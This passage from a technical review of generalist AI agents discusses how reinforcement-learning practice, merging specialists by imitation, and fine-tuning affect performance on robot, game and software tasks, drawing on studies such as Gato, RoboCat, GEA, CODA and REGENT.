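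Weltevrede and colleagues trained networks on deliberately lowered values. When they lowered the values equally at all four places, the network did nearly perfectly at new places, even with reductions ten times the highest possible return. When the reductions broke the symmetry, results at new places got worse as the reductions grew. Real recordings can easily break the symmetry too, because they may cover an action well in one level and hardly at all in an equivalent one. The experiment used an unusually tidy symmetry, but it suggests a plausible reason why value learning that works on one level can struggle across 200 levels.

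### Letting the student practise

A model trained only on fixed recordings cannot find out what its own mistakes lead to, whatever the training method. Springenberg and colleagues removed this limitation on the real stacking robot by repeatedly letting the tuned PAC model attempt the tasks, adding its attempts to the data and retraining it. Over three rounds and about 196,000 new episodes, its success rate rose from 69.8% to 84.7%, then 89.8%, then 93.2%. The model still learned offline within each round, but the data now included its own errors and the rewards that followed.

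Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning on a broader generalist. Their Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) starts from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on text and images. It first learns to imitate 2.2 million successful trajectories from robot arms, household robots, video games and phone apps. It then trains in three domains with PPO, the reinforcement learning method used for most of JAT's experts, while still imitating the original data at a lower weight.

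| Domain | After cloning | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in unseen houses | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Procgen (percentage of expert score) | 36.1% | 44.0% |
| Planning household rearrangements | 15.5% | 50.0% |
| Average of all other domains | 69.5% | 70.5% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved GEA's performance in these three domains but had almost no effect, good or bad, in the others. Atari was one of the others, and GEA's score of 32.7% there is close to Gato's.

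Szot and colleagues tested whether more copying would work as well as reinforcement learning, using a smaller model on the object-picking task. Cloning 50,000 demonstrations had given the model a 57% success rate, and further training with PPO raised it to 83%. The success rate fell when the model instead cloned 10,000 of its own successes, and also when it applied offline reinforcement learning to 10,000 of its own successes and failures. The comparison favours PPO to some extent, because PPO kept collecting fresh attempts as the model improved, while the other two methods used a single batch. Still, cloning a model's own successes adds little information about how to recover from mistakes.

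Reinforcement learning also needed cloning. When Szot and colleagues applied PPO directly to the text-and-image model, it performed worse than it had with cloning. An agent that almost never succeeds gets few rewards to learn from, and demonstrations help it succeed often enough to learn.

### Practice across many robot tasks

Practice improved GEA only in the domains where it took place, but there were just three of these. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of practice tasks. The study started with π0.5, a large robot model that follows written instructions, and had it pick up household objects in simulated rooms. The model practised on between 1 and 144 tasks, each pairing one object with one room. Before practising, it succeeded about 30% of the time.

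In each of ten rounds, the robot made 20 attempts per task. The team compared three ways of learning from them:

- Filtered cloning trains the policy on its successful attempts.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic. The robot samples 32 possible actions and carries out the one with the highest estimated return.
- Off-policy generative policy optimisation (OGPO) trains a critic and then trains the policy to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

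All three improved on the tasks they practised. With several practice tasks, best-of-N beat filtered cloning by 15 to 21 percentage points, and OGPO beat filtered cloning by 43 to 50. Policies that practised a single task did slightly better on it than the generalists did on average, much as the Atari specialists had stayed ahead.

Performance on unseen tasks depended on the number of practice tasks. After practice on one task, the robot was worse than the original model at picking up unseen objects. With more practice tasks, the two methods that use a critic improved on the original model, by up to 58 points when a familiar object appeared in a new room and up to 39 when the object was also new. Filtered cloning gained much less, and after practice on 64 tasks it was about 11 points worse than the original model on new objects.

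The kind of variety also mattered. When the robot practised with one object in up to 16 rooms, it got better in new rooms but hardly improved on new objects. When it practised with many objects in one room each, it improved on both. A new room mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object may need a different grip.

Transfer also depended on how closely the practice objects resembled the new ones. Practice with a spatula helped the robot pick up a knife more than practice with a box did, but only for the methods with a critic. Best-of-N never changes its policy, so any improvement on new objects must come from the critic. Its success rate with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the practice set grew from 64 to 144 tasks and came to include similar shapes such as soap dispensers. OGPO was better overall, but it succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time, which was worse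 than the original model. Changing the policy can evidently destroy useful behaviour that would be kept by only choosing among its existing actions.

Best-of-N also comes closer than cloning to choosing actions for their outcomes, since it selects them by estimated return. But a critic may assign high values to familiar-looking grips without representing what happens next. Korniak and colleagues did not test whether the robot would abandon a grip that had stopped working.

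All of these tasks were simulated, and in the main experiments they all involved picking things up. The team repeated the study on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks that have much less in common. Practice again improved the robot's performance on the tasks it trained on, but it caused forgetting on the others, with none of the gains seen in the picking tasks.

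## Recent systems that train specialists first and merge them by imitation

Gato's recipe of training specialists separately and then training one model to imitate them is still in use, including by language-model developers. According to *KARL* (2026), a paper on training agents to search document collections, the developers of two of the best open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, merged experts this way.

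Newer systems often filter their training data more strictly than Gato did, keeping only successful attempts. Many of their students also start from a model already trained on text, images or robot data. Some teams have measured how well a single agent does when it learns all the tasks directly by reinforcement learning, which Reed and colleagues did not do.

### Software agents that outscored their teachers

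SEAgent operates desktop software from screenshots. To build it, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one specialist each for VS Code, GIMP, Impress, VLC and Writer, all starting from UI-TARS, an open 7-billion-parameter model that could already use computers. One language model proposed training tasks of rising difficulty, and a second used the screenshots of each attempt to judge which steps were right. The reinforcement learning was closer to imitation than usual, because an action earned reward for resembling one the judge had approved, such as a click near the same spot. A separate penalty discouraged actions that had led to failure.

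The team then trained a fresh copy of UI-TARS to imitate 3,500 successful trajectories, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on all five applications. This student completed 34.5% of the test tasks. The specialists, each tested on its own application, completed 32.2%, and an agent trained directly on all five completed 30.6%. The original UI-TARS completed 11.3%.

Sun and colleagues call the student's lead substantial, but the percentages imply only about 136 test tasks, so the student solved about three more than the specialists and five more than the directly trained agent. It also required a lot of training, with five specialist runs and a further round on everything. Its lead may come from the final reinforcement learning rather than from cloning. The results include a model labelled "General SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) at 27.9%, which is probably the student before that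 last stage. If so, the clone did worse than both the specialists and the directly trained agent, and the last stage added 6.6 points.

*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of cloning, because its student learned by cloning alone. It splits the work between a planner, which describes the next step, and a fixed executor, which turns the description into clicks. Four specialist planners were trained on scientific programs for algebra, biochemistry, maps and astronomy. The student, a new planner, then learned to imitate about 770 trajectories that a judging model had marked as successful. Averaged over eight attempts per task, the student succeeded 21.0% of the time and the specialists 14.4%.

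A clone can outscore its teachers like this because of the filter. If P(τ) is the probability that a specialist produces trajectory τ, then the probability of τ in the filtered data is

P(τ | success) = P(τ) / P(success)

for successful trajectories and zero for all others. Suppose a specialist completes a task through a menu in 10% of its attempts and with a keyboard shortcut in 5%, and fails in the other 85%. The filtered data then show the menu two thirds of the time, the shortcut one third of the time, and no failures. If the software always responds in the same way, a perfect clone of these data would succeed at that task every time.

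The filter lets some failures through. When Sun and colleagues tested their best judge on scientific software, about 30% of the trajectories it judged successful had failed, though the share may differ for the specialists' own trajectories.

Filtering would work just as well with a single specialist, so CODA's result doesn't show that merging helped. One could test this by training a separate student to imitate each specialist's successes and comparing those students with the merged one. Filtering alone may not explain the gain, though. The share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 32.1% for the specialists to 40.0% for the student. This figure should have changed little if the student had only become more consistent at tasks its teachers could already do.

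### Robot hands with up to thousands of specialists

Specialists for robot hands are often nearly perfect, which leaves a student little room to improve on them. Lee, Heo and Yang (2026), in *UniDex-ViTac*, trained ten specialists to pick up one object each, guided by recordings of human grasps. They kept a trajectory only if its specialist then succeeded in five further trials from varied starting positions. A transformer that cloned 10,000 of these trajectories succeeded 68.3% of the time, while the specialists succeeded 94.3% of the time. The gap was 4 percentage points for a bleach bottle and 47 for a mug.

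The student received only a point cloud of the scene from a camera, the robot's joint positions and four touch signals. The specialists also had the object's exact position, mass and friction, and a human motion to follow. The missing position is probably not the main problem, because students given the object's identity and exact position instead of the camera's view did worse, at 53.4% without touch signals and 58.4% with them. However, those students still lacked the human motion and had a different training schedule.

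*UniGraspTransformer* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used far more specialists, one for each of 3,200 objects. Their success rate averaged 94.1%, and each supplied 1,000 successful trajectories for training the student. With camera-based input, the student beat UniDexGrasp++, an earlier system with a more complicated training procedure, by 3.5 percentage points on familiar objects and 10.1 points on objects from unfamiliar categories. A policy trained with PPO had a success rate of only 20.6% on familiar objects in the same setting.

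*AdaDexTrack* (Adalibieke, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot hand to follow a planned motion for itself and an object, such as turning a hammer over. The team grouped the planned motions by meaning and trained one specialist per group, up to 505 in all. They judged that DAgger would take too much computation with so many specialists to query, so they trained the student by cloning the specialists' successful trajectories instead. At three hours each on one graphics processor, 505 specialists would take about 1,500 processor-hours to train, roughly four times as long as the student.

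The clone succeeded on 62.2% of new motions but only 24.1% of motions with new objects. Most of the new motions probably had close variants in the training data, because Adalibieke and colleagues had generated up to ten variants of each original motion and split the whole collection at random. They then froze the clone and used reinforcement learning to train a second network that adjusts the clone's inputs and corrects its actions. This raised success to 89.0% on new motions and 46.1% on new objects.

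### Specialists in place of human demonstrators

General robot models usually learn new tasks from human demonstrations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested in *RLDG* whether data from reinforcement-learned specialists works better. They fine-tuned two general models, OpenVLA and Octo, on either human or specialist data, with the same number of successful episodes in each case. The special​ists' data gave higher success rates on every task, including plugging in connectors, which takes sub-millimetre precision. With a VGA plug, OpenVLA reached 100% success after training on 45 episodes from a specialist but needed 300 from humans.

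To find out why, the team took human demonstrations of another insertion task and replaced each action with the one the specialist would have chosen in the same situation. This closed most of the gap, so the main advantage of the specialist's data was better actions. At one point, for example, the specialist moved decisively towards the hole, while the human movements were small and only slightly biased in the right direction. The rest of the gap arose because the specialist's data covered more useful situations.

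A student can also copy behavior that works only for the specialist. In a task where the robot puts an object in a bowl, the specialist had learned to save time by letting go as soon as the object cleared the rim. The student's timing was less precise, so it sometimes let go too early and the object bounced out.

Xu and colleagues also merged specialists for USB, Ethernet and VGA plugs into one student. On four unseen types of connector, the OpenVLA student succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts, the Octo student in 50, and the best single specialist in 49. Merging may have helped OpenVLA, but so may its 7 billion parameters and its earlier training on 970,000 robot episodes. The bowl task suggests that size and earlier training matter a lot, because OpenVLA beat the specialist there without any merging. All the reinforcement-learned data for that task came from one specialist, but with a new object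 and background, OpenVLA succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts and the specialist in 1.

In SEAgent and CODA, the student and the specialists started from essentially the same model, so pretraining matters less when comparing them. Pretraining may still explain how CODA's student could learn from only 770 trajectories, when Gato had about 2,100 for each Meta-World task.

### Merging compared with direct training

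Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, come closest to isolating what goes wrong when several experts share a student. They trained language models on four tasks: customer service for an airline and for a telecoms company, sudoku, and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their score is the chance that four attempts at a problem all succeed. The last row of this table gives the average of that score over the four tasks for their 8-billion-parameter model, and the other rows give success rates:

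| System | Specialists | Specialists' score | Student's score | One agent trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 5 | 32.2% | 34.5% | 30.6% |
| UniDex-ViTac | 10 | 94.3% | 68.3% | 56.0% |
| AdaDexTrack, clone only, new motions | up to 505 | – | 62.2% | 43.0% |
| AdaDexTrack, clone only, new objects | up to 505 | – | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 53.5% | 56.7% | 55.4% |

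CODA is missing because Sun and colleagues describe direct training as "suboptimal" without giving a score.

Merging might work better because tasks can interfere with each other during reinforcement learning, because a specialist has less to explore, or because filtering removes failures before the student trains on them. UniDex-ViTac narrows these down somewhat. Its directly trained agent had the same rewards, observations and network as a specialist, and ten times as many updates spread over ten objects, so it had about as much practice per object. It also had exact object information that the student lacked, yet it still did worse than the student. Interference is a likely cause, but so is limited network capacity, because a network the size of one specialist had to handle all ten objects, while the student was a transformer. The comparison is also inexact because the 56.0% was measured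 at the end of training, while the student's score comes from a separate final test.

AdaDexTrack provides some evidence that imitating specialists helps an agent explore. Adalibieke and colleagues re-implemented an earlier method, DexTrack, which trains one agent on everything by reinforcement learning but also rewards it for imitating the specialists' actions. It succeeded on 76.1% of new motions, compared with 43.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 62.2% for the clone. On new objects it reached 39.6%, well above both. The specialists' actions probably led the agent to behaviour it would not have found by itself, and reinforcement learning then improved on what it had copied. GEA also needed both imitation and reinforcement learning.

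Merging specialists can also make tasks interfere with each other. On the telecoms task, the 8-billion-parameter specialist of Wang and colleagues scored 67.8%, and a clone of that specialist alone scored 67.7%, so compounding errors were not the main difficulty. But when one student cloned both the airline and telecoms specialists, its telecoms score fell to 57.9%. Doubling the data raised it only to 59.3%.

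They blame the cloning loss, which penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything an expert did. A student with limited capacity then spreads its probability over many behaviours and does none of them well. In their simplest example, an agent sees a 0 or a 1, writes a digit as a note, and must then output the number it saw while looking only at the note. One expert handles only 0 and always outputs 0, so it can write any note. The other does the same with 1. A student that clones both learns to write random notes and then guess, so it is right half the time. A student that copied the number into its note would always be right, but its cloning loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to notes that the experts sometimes wrote.

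The remedy is to let the student act and have the experts score what it does. The loss becomes

L = average over the student's own outputs y of [log π_S(y) − log π_E(y)]

where π_S(y) and π_E(y) are the probabilities that the student and the relevant expert give to y. The student now pays heavily for doing things the expert would almost never do, and much less for leaving out some of the expert's habits. In the example, the student that copies the number has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, because it never writes half of the expert's notes. The one that guesses has an infinite loss. This method fails if the student starts out so weak that it never produces a good output, so Wang and colleagues clone first and switch to it afterwards. The telecoms score then rose from 57.9% to 72.1%.

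They also tested their explanation using cloning alone. They removed the 18% of training tokens to which their successful merged model assigned noticeably lower probability than the specialist did, and added more data to replace them. The telecoms score rose to 67.0%. Because doubling the data had helped so little, most of this gain must come from removing the conflicting behaviour. The filter requires a merged model that already works, so it is useful only for diagnosis.

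In the same study, the results of direct training were more uneven than weak. The agent also started from the clone of all four specialists, then practised them all by reinforcement learning. It beat the specialists on sudoku (84.6% against 73.7%) and Mastermind (48.0% against 38.7%), but scored 54.9% on telecoms against the specialist's 67.8%. Its training eventually collapsed, so these scores come from the best version before the collapse. Wang and colleagues conclude that direct training underperforms, which is fair for telecoms, but the averages differ by only 1.3 points.

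Other experiments with language models are less favourable to merging. On four reasoning tasks in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student that learned from specialists' scores of its own outputs quickly approached the specialists' average of 44.7 points, then stopped improving. Reinforcement learning on all four tasks together was slower but reached 47.7, so interference between tasks did not hold it below the specialists' average. A third method, which took the direction of each update from the specialists but also used the task's rewards, reached 58.8 and beat the specialist for each task.

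*KARL* trains one expert to find obscure facts and another to write reports from biomedical literature, then trains a single model to imitate both. On these two tasks, the imitating model does about as well as a model trained on both by reinforcement learning. On other search tasks, which neither model had trained on, the model trained by reinforcement learning does better.

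## Fine-tuning experiments on tasks left out of training

One argument for building Gato was that a generalist agent should be able to learn new tasks from a little extra data. To test this, researchers fine-tune the model on recordings of a new task. The task can be new in several ways. A robot may have to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes, or achieve a new objective with familiar hardware. It may also have to work in a new domain, with different hardware or a different kind of environment. A model that can handle new shapes may still fail in a new domain.

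### Gato's four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues left every recording of four tasks out of Gato's training data. The tasks were swinging up a pole attached to a cart in the Control Suite, an assembly task for Meta-World's simulated arm, a DM Lab level where the agent must collect green apples before gold ones, and the Atari game Boxing. Gato's context window was too short to hold useful demonstrations, so the team fine-tuned the weights instead.

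To save computation, they used models with 364 million parameters, about a third of Gato's size. They compared four starting points:

- pretraining on all of Gato's data
- pretraining only on data from the new task's own domain
- pretraining only on text and images, with no control data
- no pretraining at all

The researchers then trained each model for 10,000 steps on 1, 3, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes of the new task, drawn at random from the 2,000 episodes with the highest returns. They repeated the draw three times.

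On the cartpole and assembly tasks, where the model receives numbers and no images, pretraining on all the data worked best and pretraining on the same domain came second. The margin was smaller on assembly but held for every amount of fine-tuning data. Pretraining on text and images didn't help on cartpole and hurt performance on assembly, so the advantage of the full mixture probably came from other control domains, several of which use the same physics simulator. Gato had also trained on 45 other tasks with the Meta-World arm, and probably on other Control Suite tasks with the cart and pole, so both results show transfer to a new objective with a familiar body.

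The apple level also set a new objective in a familiar environment. Pretraining on other DM Lab levels was enough to get close to the maximum reward of 19, so other domains could add little. Pretraining on text and images did help here compared with no pretraining, which Reed and colleagues suggest is because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural.

In Boxing, the model with no pretraining seemed to do better than all three pretrained ones. The researchers attribute this to Boxing looking very different from the rest of the data. If so, it must also look very different from other Atari games, because pretraining on Atari alone did not help either. Atari games differ in their images, controls and strategy, so Boxing is the closest of the four tasks to a new domain. But one game is weak evidence, and on five other held-out Atari games, Lee, Nachum and colleagues found that pretrained networks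 beat one trained from scratch, although their comparison also mixed different training methods.

Pretraining can also help at first and then hinder learning later. Korniak and colleagues compared a critic trained on 64 robot tasks with a new critic, using unseen objects. The pretrained critic started well ahead, but the new one caught up after one more round of practice and then overtook it. They suggest that the pretrained network may have lost some of its ability to learn.

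Gato's fine-tuning scores are also somewhat inflated. Reed and colleagues tested each model every 100 training steps for ten episodes, averaged five consecutive tests, and reported the highest of these averages. If a model's true success rate were 50% throughout, an average over 50 episodes would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The 100 tests contain 20 separate groups of five, and the best of their averages would be about 63%. This method also uses 1,000 episodes in the environment to choose the best version of a model that may have trained on a single demonstration. All four starting points were scored this way, so their ranking is more reliable than the scores.

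### New shapes for the stacking robot

The robot experiments with Gato mostly tested whether it could stack objects with new shapes. Its training data contained about 400,000 successful stacks, nearly all in simulation, but left out five sets of three objects. Without fine-tuning, Gato roughly matched BC-IMP, the stacking specialist, on these shapes. On one set it did better, with a success rate of 50.5% compared with 39.3% for BC-IMP.

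Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned Gato on recordings of an expert stacking the unseen shapes. Gato reached the expert's level after 10 episodes, both in simulation and on the real robot. It exceeded that level with 100 to 1,000 episodes and did slightly worse with 5,000.

Gato needed only ten episodes because it had little left to learn. The expert was a policy trained in simulation, apparently the same one that had supplied Gato's original stacking data, so Gato had already learned the expert's way of grasping and placing objects. The fine-tuning also used return conditioning, which may explain how Gato beat the expert.

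Larger models needed fewer episodes. In simulation, the 364-million-parameter model overfitted when it had only one episode, which lowered its performance, and the 79-million-parameter model was clearly worse than both larger ones.

In an appendix, Reed and colleagues compare pretraining datasets for the same stacking task, again using 364-million-parameter models in simulation. The model pretrained only on stacking data did best overall. After one episode of fine-tuning, it matched an agent trained by critic-regularised regression, the offline method used to produce Gato's Manipulation Playground data, and with more episodes it beat that agent. Even a model pretrained only on the Control Suite beat the model pretrained on the full mixture, both before fine-tuning and with plenty of fine-tuning data.

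This is the opposite of the result on the cartpole and assembly tasks, where the full mixture was best. The difference may arise because only the shapes were new here, so training on stacking helped most, and stacking data made up just 2.7% of Gato's training. Reed and colleagues also take the stacking result as a sign that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to robot tasks.

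### Blue on green

In a harder test, the robot had to stack the blue object on the green one, using shapes it had not trained on. In all of Gato's stacking data, the robot put red on blue. People steered the arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. The team fine-tuned Gato on these and found that adding simulated demonstrations of the new task, at 10% of the mixture, helped.

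The fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a model trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). Because Gato's context on the real robot was a single timestep, it had to store the new objective in its weights.

The model trained from scratch consistently moved towards the blue object and sometimes picked it up and placed it on the green one, but it almost never achieved a stable stack. The demonstrations had therefore taught it which object to move but not how to stack it. Gato had already learned to stack during pretraining, so it needed the demonstrations mainly to learn which objects to stack.

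This is good evidence of transfer to a new objective, but it does not show that the breadth of Gato's training was responsible. The team reported no blue-on-green result for a model pretrained only on stacking. Since that model did best with new shapes, it might have matched or beaten Gato here too.

### RoboCat and goal images

A year after Gato, many of the same researchers built *RoboCat*, a generalist agent for robot arms alone (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023). They kept Gato's transformer architecture and size (1.18 billion parameters) but trained the model on 240 manipulation tasks. The data came from reinforcement-learned experts, people operating the robots, and earlier versions of RoboCat.

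RoboCat is given its task as a picture of the finished result at every timestep. To lift an apple, for example, it gets an image of an apple in the gripper. Failed attempts can therefore serve as training data. If the robot drops the apple, the last image of the episode shows it on the workspace floor, and the recording becomes an example of how to reach that state. For successful episodes, half the time the goal image comes from a different success at the same task, so that the model learns to achieve the result without matching the picture exactly.

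On most of its simulated block-building tasks, but not on building towers, RoboCat succeeded at a rate within 10% of its reinforcement-learned experts' rate, even though the experts were given the exact positions of the objects and RoboCat had only camera images.

The team then fine-tuned RoboCat separately on 13 new real-robot tasks, using demonstrations from human operators:

| New task | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | Human operators |
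|---|---|---|---|
| Putting fruit in a bowl | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| Taking fruit out of a bowl | 64% | 72% | 89% |
| Fitting shapes into a board | 6% | 13% | 84% |
| Taking shapes out of a board | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Lifting a gear with a three-fingered hand | 56% | 86% | 88% |

The tasks with bowls and boards have new objectives but use an arm RoboCat had already trained with. RoboCat had learned to lift fruit, but it had never handled the wooden shapes. Fitting them into the board requires turning each one to match its hole, and RoboCat mostly failed at this. The last task is to lift a gear with a new arm and hand that take 14 control signals. RoboCat had lifted gears before, but with a two-fingered gripper and arms that take five or seven. An earlier version of the model could not do this task at all without fine-tuning.

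For comparison, Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had been pretrained only to interpret images. They tried 59 of these and kept the best two, which did very poorly on the new real-robot tasks even with 1,000 demonstrations. In simulation, one of them stacked blue on green 36% of the time after training on 500 demonstrations, 60% after 1,000 and 87% after more than 10,000. Pretraining on robot data evidently replaces a lot of demonstrations, but it may not explain the whole difference, because these networks also had a different architecture and loss and no memory of earlier timesteps.

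Bousmalis and colleagues chose the best checkpoint more carefully than the Gato team had. They tested each checkpoint on 25 episodes, then ran the best one on 100 new episodes and reported only the results from those 100.

### Separating the kinds of novelty

To test what RoboCat could transfer, the team trained a second model, RoboCat-lim, only on stacking, towers and pyramids, and left out particular objects and colour orders. In one test, Gato's blue-on-green task on the real robot, RoboCat-lim's success rate was 0% before fine-tuning, 82% after fine-tuning on 100 human demonstrations and 88% after 500, compared with Gato's 60%.

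However, the test was easier for RoboCat-lim than for Gato. RoboCat-lim had already trained on this set of objects, and its simulated tasks included several other colour orders, such as red on green. Both the shapes and any variation in colour order were new to Gato. The 28-point gap therefore reflects the closer match between RoboCat-lim's training and the test, as well as any advantage of RoboCat's design.

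RoboCat-lim could do some new tasks without fine-tuning. In simulation, it stacked blue on green with one type of arm but not with another. It also used one arm to stack shapes it had previously handled only with the other arm, which shows that some of what it learned about the shapes carried over between robots. With the three-fingered hand, its success rate rose from 0% to 69% after fine-tuning, though the paper elsewhere reports nearly 80%.

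The source of the demonstrations mattered too. With 100 episodes of blue-on-green, RoboCat-lim reached 82% success when it learned from people and 63% when it learned from an expert agent. With 500 episodes, the gap shrank to 88% and 84%, a difference that could easily be chance over 100 attempts. Xu and colleagues found that data from reinforcement-learned specialists worked better than data from human demonstrators. The usefulness of an expert's data probably depends more on the particular expert and task than on whether the expert is a person or a program.

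More varied robot data helped the full RoboCat do better than RoboCat-lim, even on the tasks RoboCat-lim had specialised in. The full RoboCat also learned the fruit-and-bowl tasks better, presumably because it had practised lifting fruit. Training on Atari games and web pages had helped Gato little or not at all on the stacking robot. On shapes included in training, RoboCat, Gato and BC-IMP averaged 80%, 78% and 79%, but on one set of shapes RoboCat scored 68% and Gato 96%.

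Performance on training tasks was a poor predictor of performance on held-out tasks. Bousmalis and colleagues compared Gato's image encoder with a new one pretrained on a wide range of images. Gato's encoder did better on most of the training tasks but generally worse on held-out ones. The new encoder also needed an extra training objective, predicting what the camera would see a few steps later. In small models, predicting five steps ahead gave 50% better results on held-out tasks than predicting the rest of the current image. Gato lacked such an objective, which may have limited its transfer as well as its scores.

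### Learning from its own attempts

Human demonstrations are slow to collect, so the RoboCat team had the robots produce more data. They fine-tuned earlier versions of the model on 500 or 1,000 demonstrations of a new task and let the robot practise that task by itself. They then added these attempts to the training data and trained a new generalist agent on the expanded dataset.

The paper's counts of successful and failed attempts make it possible to compare the models that collected the data with the final RoboCat:

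| Real-robot task | Success while collecting data | Final RoboCat |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a carrot | 33% | 50% |
| Lifting a cucumber | 42% | 50% |
| Lifting a pepper | 24% | 49% |
| Lifting a potato | 28% | 67% |
| Lifting an apple | 57% | 40% |
| Lifting a banana | 42% | 59% |
| Lifting a peach | 18% | 57% |
| Stacking blue on green | 52% | 45% |
| Building a tower | 38% | 23% |
| Building an inverted pyramid | 9% | 17% |

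The success rate rose on seven of the ten tasks and fell on three, and the average went from 34% to 46%. The two columns are not strictly comparable. People counted the final successes, but for many of the tasks, the earlier attempts were judged by a trained classifier that is right about 90% of the time. The final model was also trained on more human demonstrations of most of the tasks, and on data from many other tasks.

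A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the robot's own attempts. The RoboCat team trained two 364-million-parameter models on block building and 500 demonstrations of each of four new tasks, and only one was also trained on the robot's attempts. That model did better on all four tasks. But in the experiments of Szot and colleagues, a model got worse when it cloned its own successes. The RoboCat team trained a new model on old and new data together, and also used failed attempts by giving them new goal images. Either difference might explain why self-generated data helped RoboCat.

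Bousmalis and colleagues call this process self-improvement, but people decide when to collect data, and the model does not learn while it acts. The researchers demonstrated one round. The process also takes a lot of robot time, with over 12,000 attempts at the tower alone.

### Controlled tests on newer robot models

Robot developers now commonly pretrain models on broad data and then fine-tune them on carefully chosen recordings of the target task, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Most of these newer models learn from human demonstrators rather than reinforcement-learned experts, but researchers have tested their transfer more rigorously than Gato's.

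The most careful comparison is Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot data, fine-tuned it on new tasks, such as slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor, and compared it with models trained from scratch on each task. The people running the real robots did not know which model they were testing.

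On four of the five new real-robot tasks, the pretrained model completed significantly more of the steps than a model trained from scratch, and on two of them it had a significantly higher success rate. In simulation, it matched the model trained from scratch with less than 30% as much task data. When the robot had to set a breakfast table, the pretrained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the model trained from scratch did with all of them. These tasks are new objectives for familiar robots. The results support Gato's blue-on-green experiment, though the advantage is usually much smaller than it was there, where the success rates were 60% and 0.5%.

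Broader pretraining helped most when task data were scarce. With 15% of the simulated demonstrations, performance rose each time the team enlarged the pretraining set, including when they added data from other types of robot. The team suggests that a smaller pretraining set may be enough when demonstrations are plentiful.

In a later study from the same institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 89 robot models on different mixtures of data. Although text and images had done little for Gato on most tasks, adding questions and answers about images substantially improved these models' performance on unseen tasks. It had no significant effect on familiar ones. In one type of unseen task, a robot that had learned to put object A on C and B on D had to put A on D. With all the useful kinds of data combined, the model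 succeeded in 72.6% of its attempts at unseen simulated tasks, without fine-tuning.

This is compatible with Gato's results. Lin and colleagues gave their robots written instructions and camera images, so a better grasp of language and images could help directly. Gato's cartpole and assembly tasks involved neither. The apple level did use images, and text and image data had helped there. Lin and colleagues also chose image data suited to robots, such as questions about where objects are. They found that recordings from other robots worked best when used in an early phase of training and then left out of the next. Gato mixed all its data from start to finish, which may be why the stacking-only model beat it.

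The choice of pretraining data can matter more than whether a model is pretrained at all. In *HUMANO* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots, a model pretrained on the benchmark's own data reached 54.4% success after fine-tuning. The same model pretrained on another collection, SIMPLE, reached 16.4% after the same fine-tuning. After pretraining on the benchmark's own data, five passes of fine-tuning also beat 73 passes of training from scratch. Such pretraining resembles Gato's same-domain condition, so these results support pretraining on closely related tasks more than pretraining on a broad range of tasks.

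Unfamiliar objects remain difficult for models even after fine-tuning. In *EBench*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four general robot models on the same 6,600 demonstrations of 26 tasks. When they swapped in unfamiliar objects of the same types, InternVLA-A1's success rate fell from 33.1% to 20.8%, while π0.5's fell only from 44.9% to 39.8%. Since the models had the same fine-tuning data, the difference must come from their designs or pretraining.

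New combinations of skills are harder still. *RoboCasa365* (2026) tested four methods on unseen household tasks that combine several skills, after training them on 300 other tasks. Without fine-tuning, their success rates ranged from 0.7% to 4.4%.

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, and scores on the new task don't measure this loss. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), a robot model pretrained on 117 simulated tasks learned one more from a small set of demonstrations. As it improved on the new task, it got steadily worse at the old ones, and with further training it sometimes got worse at the new task too. Bousmalis and colleagues likewise warn that a fine-tuned RoboCat may lose its earlier skills. Their experiment therefore required a separate fine-tuned model for each of its 13 new tasks. To get a single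 model that could do both old and new tasks, they had to retrain the generalist on all the data.

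## Experiments on adapting to new tasks without retraining

Fine-tuning takes time and data for every new task, and it can erase old skills. An agent that learned a new task from examples in its input would avoid both problems, because its weights would stay the same. Gato's developers tried this by prompting the model with demonstrations from environments it had never trained on. In these early tests, the demonstrations did not significantly improve its performance.

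The team blamed the short context window, which could hold only a small part of a demonstration in tasks with images. A longer window took much more computing power, because the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the window's length.

Gato's training may have been as much of an obstacle as its limited context window. Every prompt in training came from a task that Gato was also learning from many other episodes. The prompt only had to identify the task, so Gato never had to learn a task from a prompt. A longer window would not have changed that. Later experiments help distinguish the two explanations.

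### Retrieve and Play

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, began with an agent that has no trained policy at all. They call it Retrieve and Play, and it works in three steps:

1. Store every state from a few expert demonstrations of the new task, along with the action the expert took there.
2. At each step, find the stored state closest to the current one.
3. Carry out the action recorded for that state.

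For a simulated robot, "closest" means the smallest straight-line distance between two lists of sensor readings. For Atari, a standard network trained on photographs first turns the last four frames into 512 numbers, and the agent compares those.

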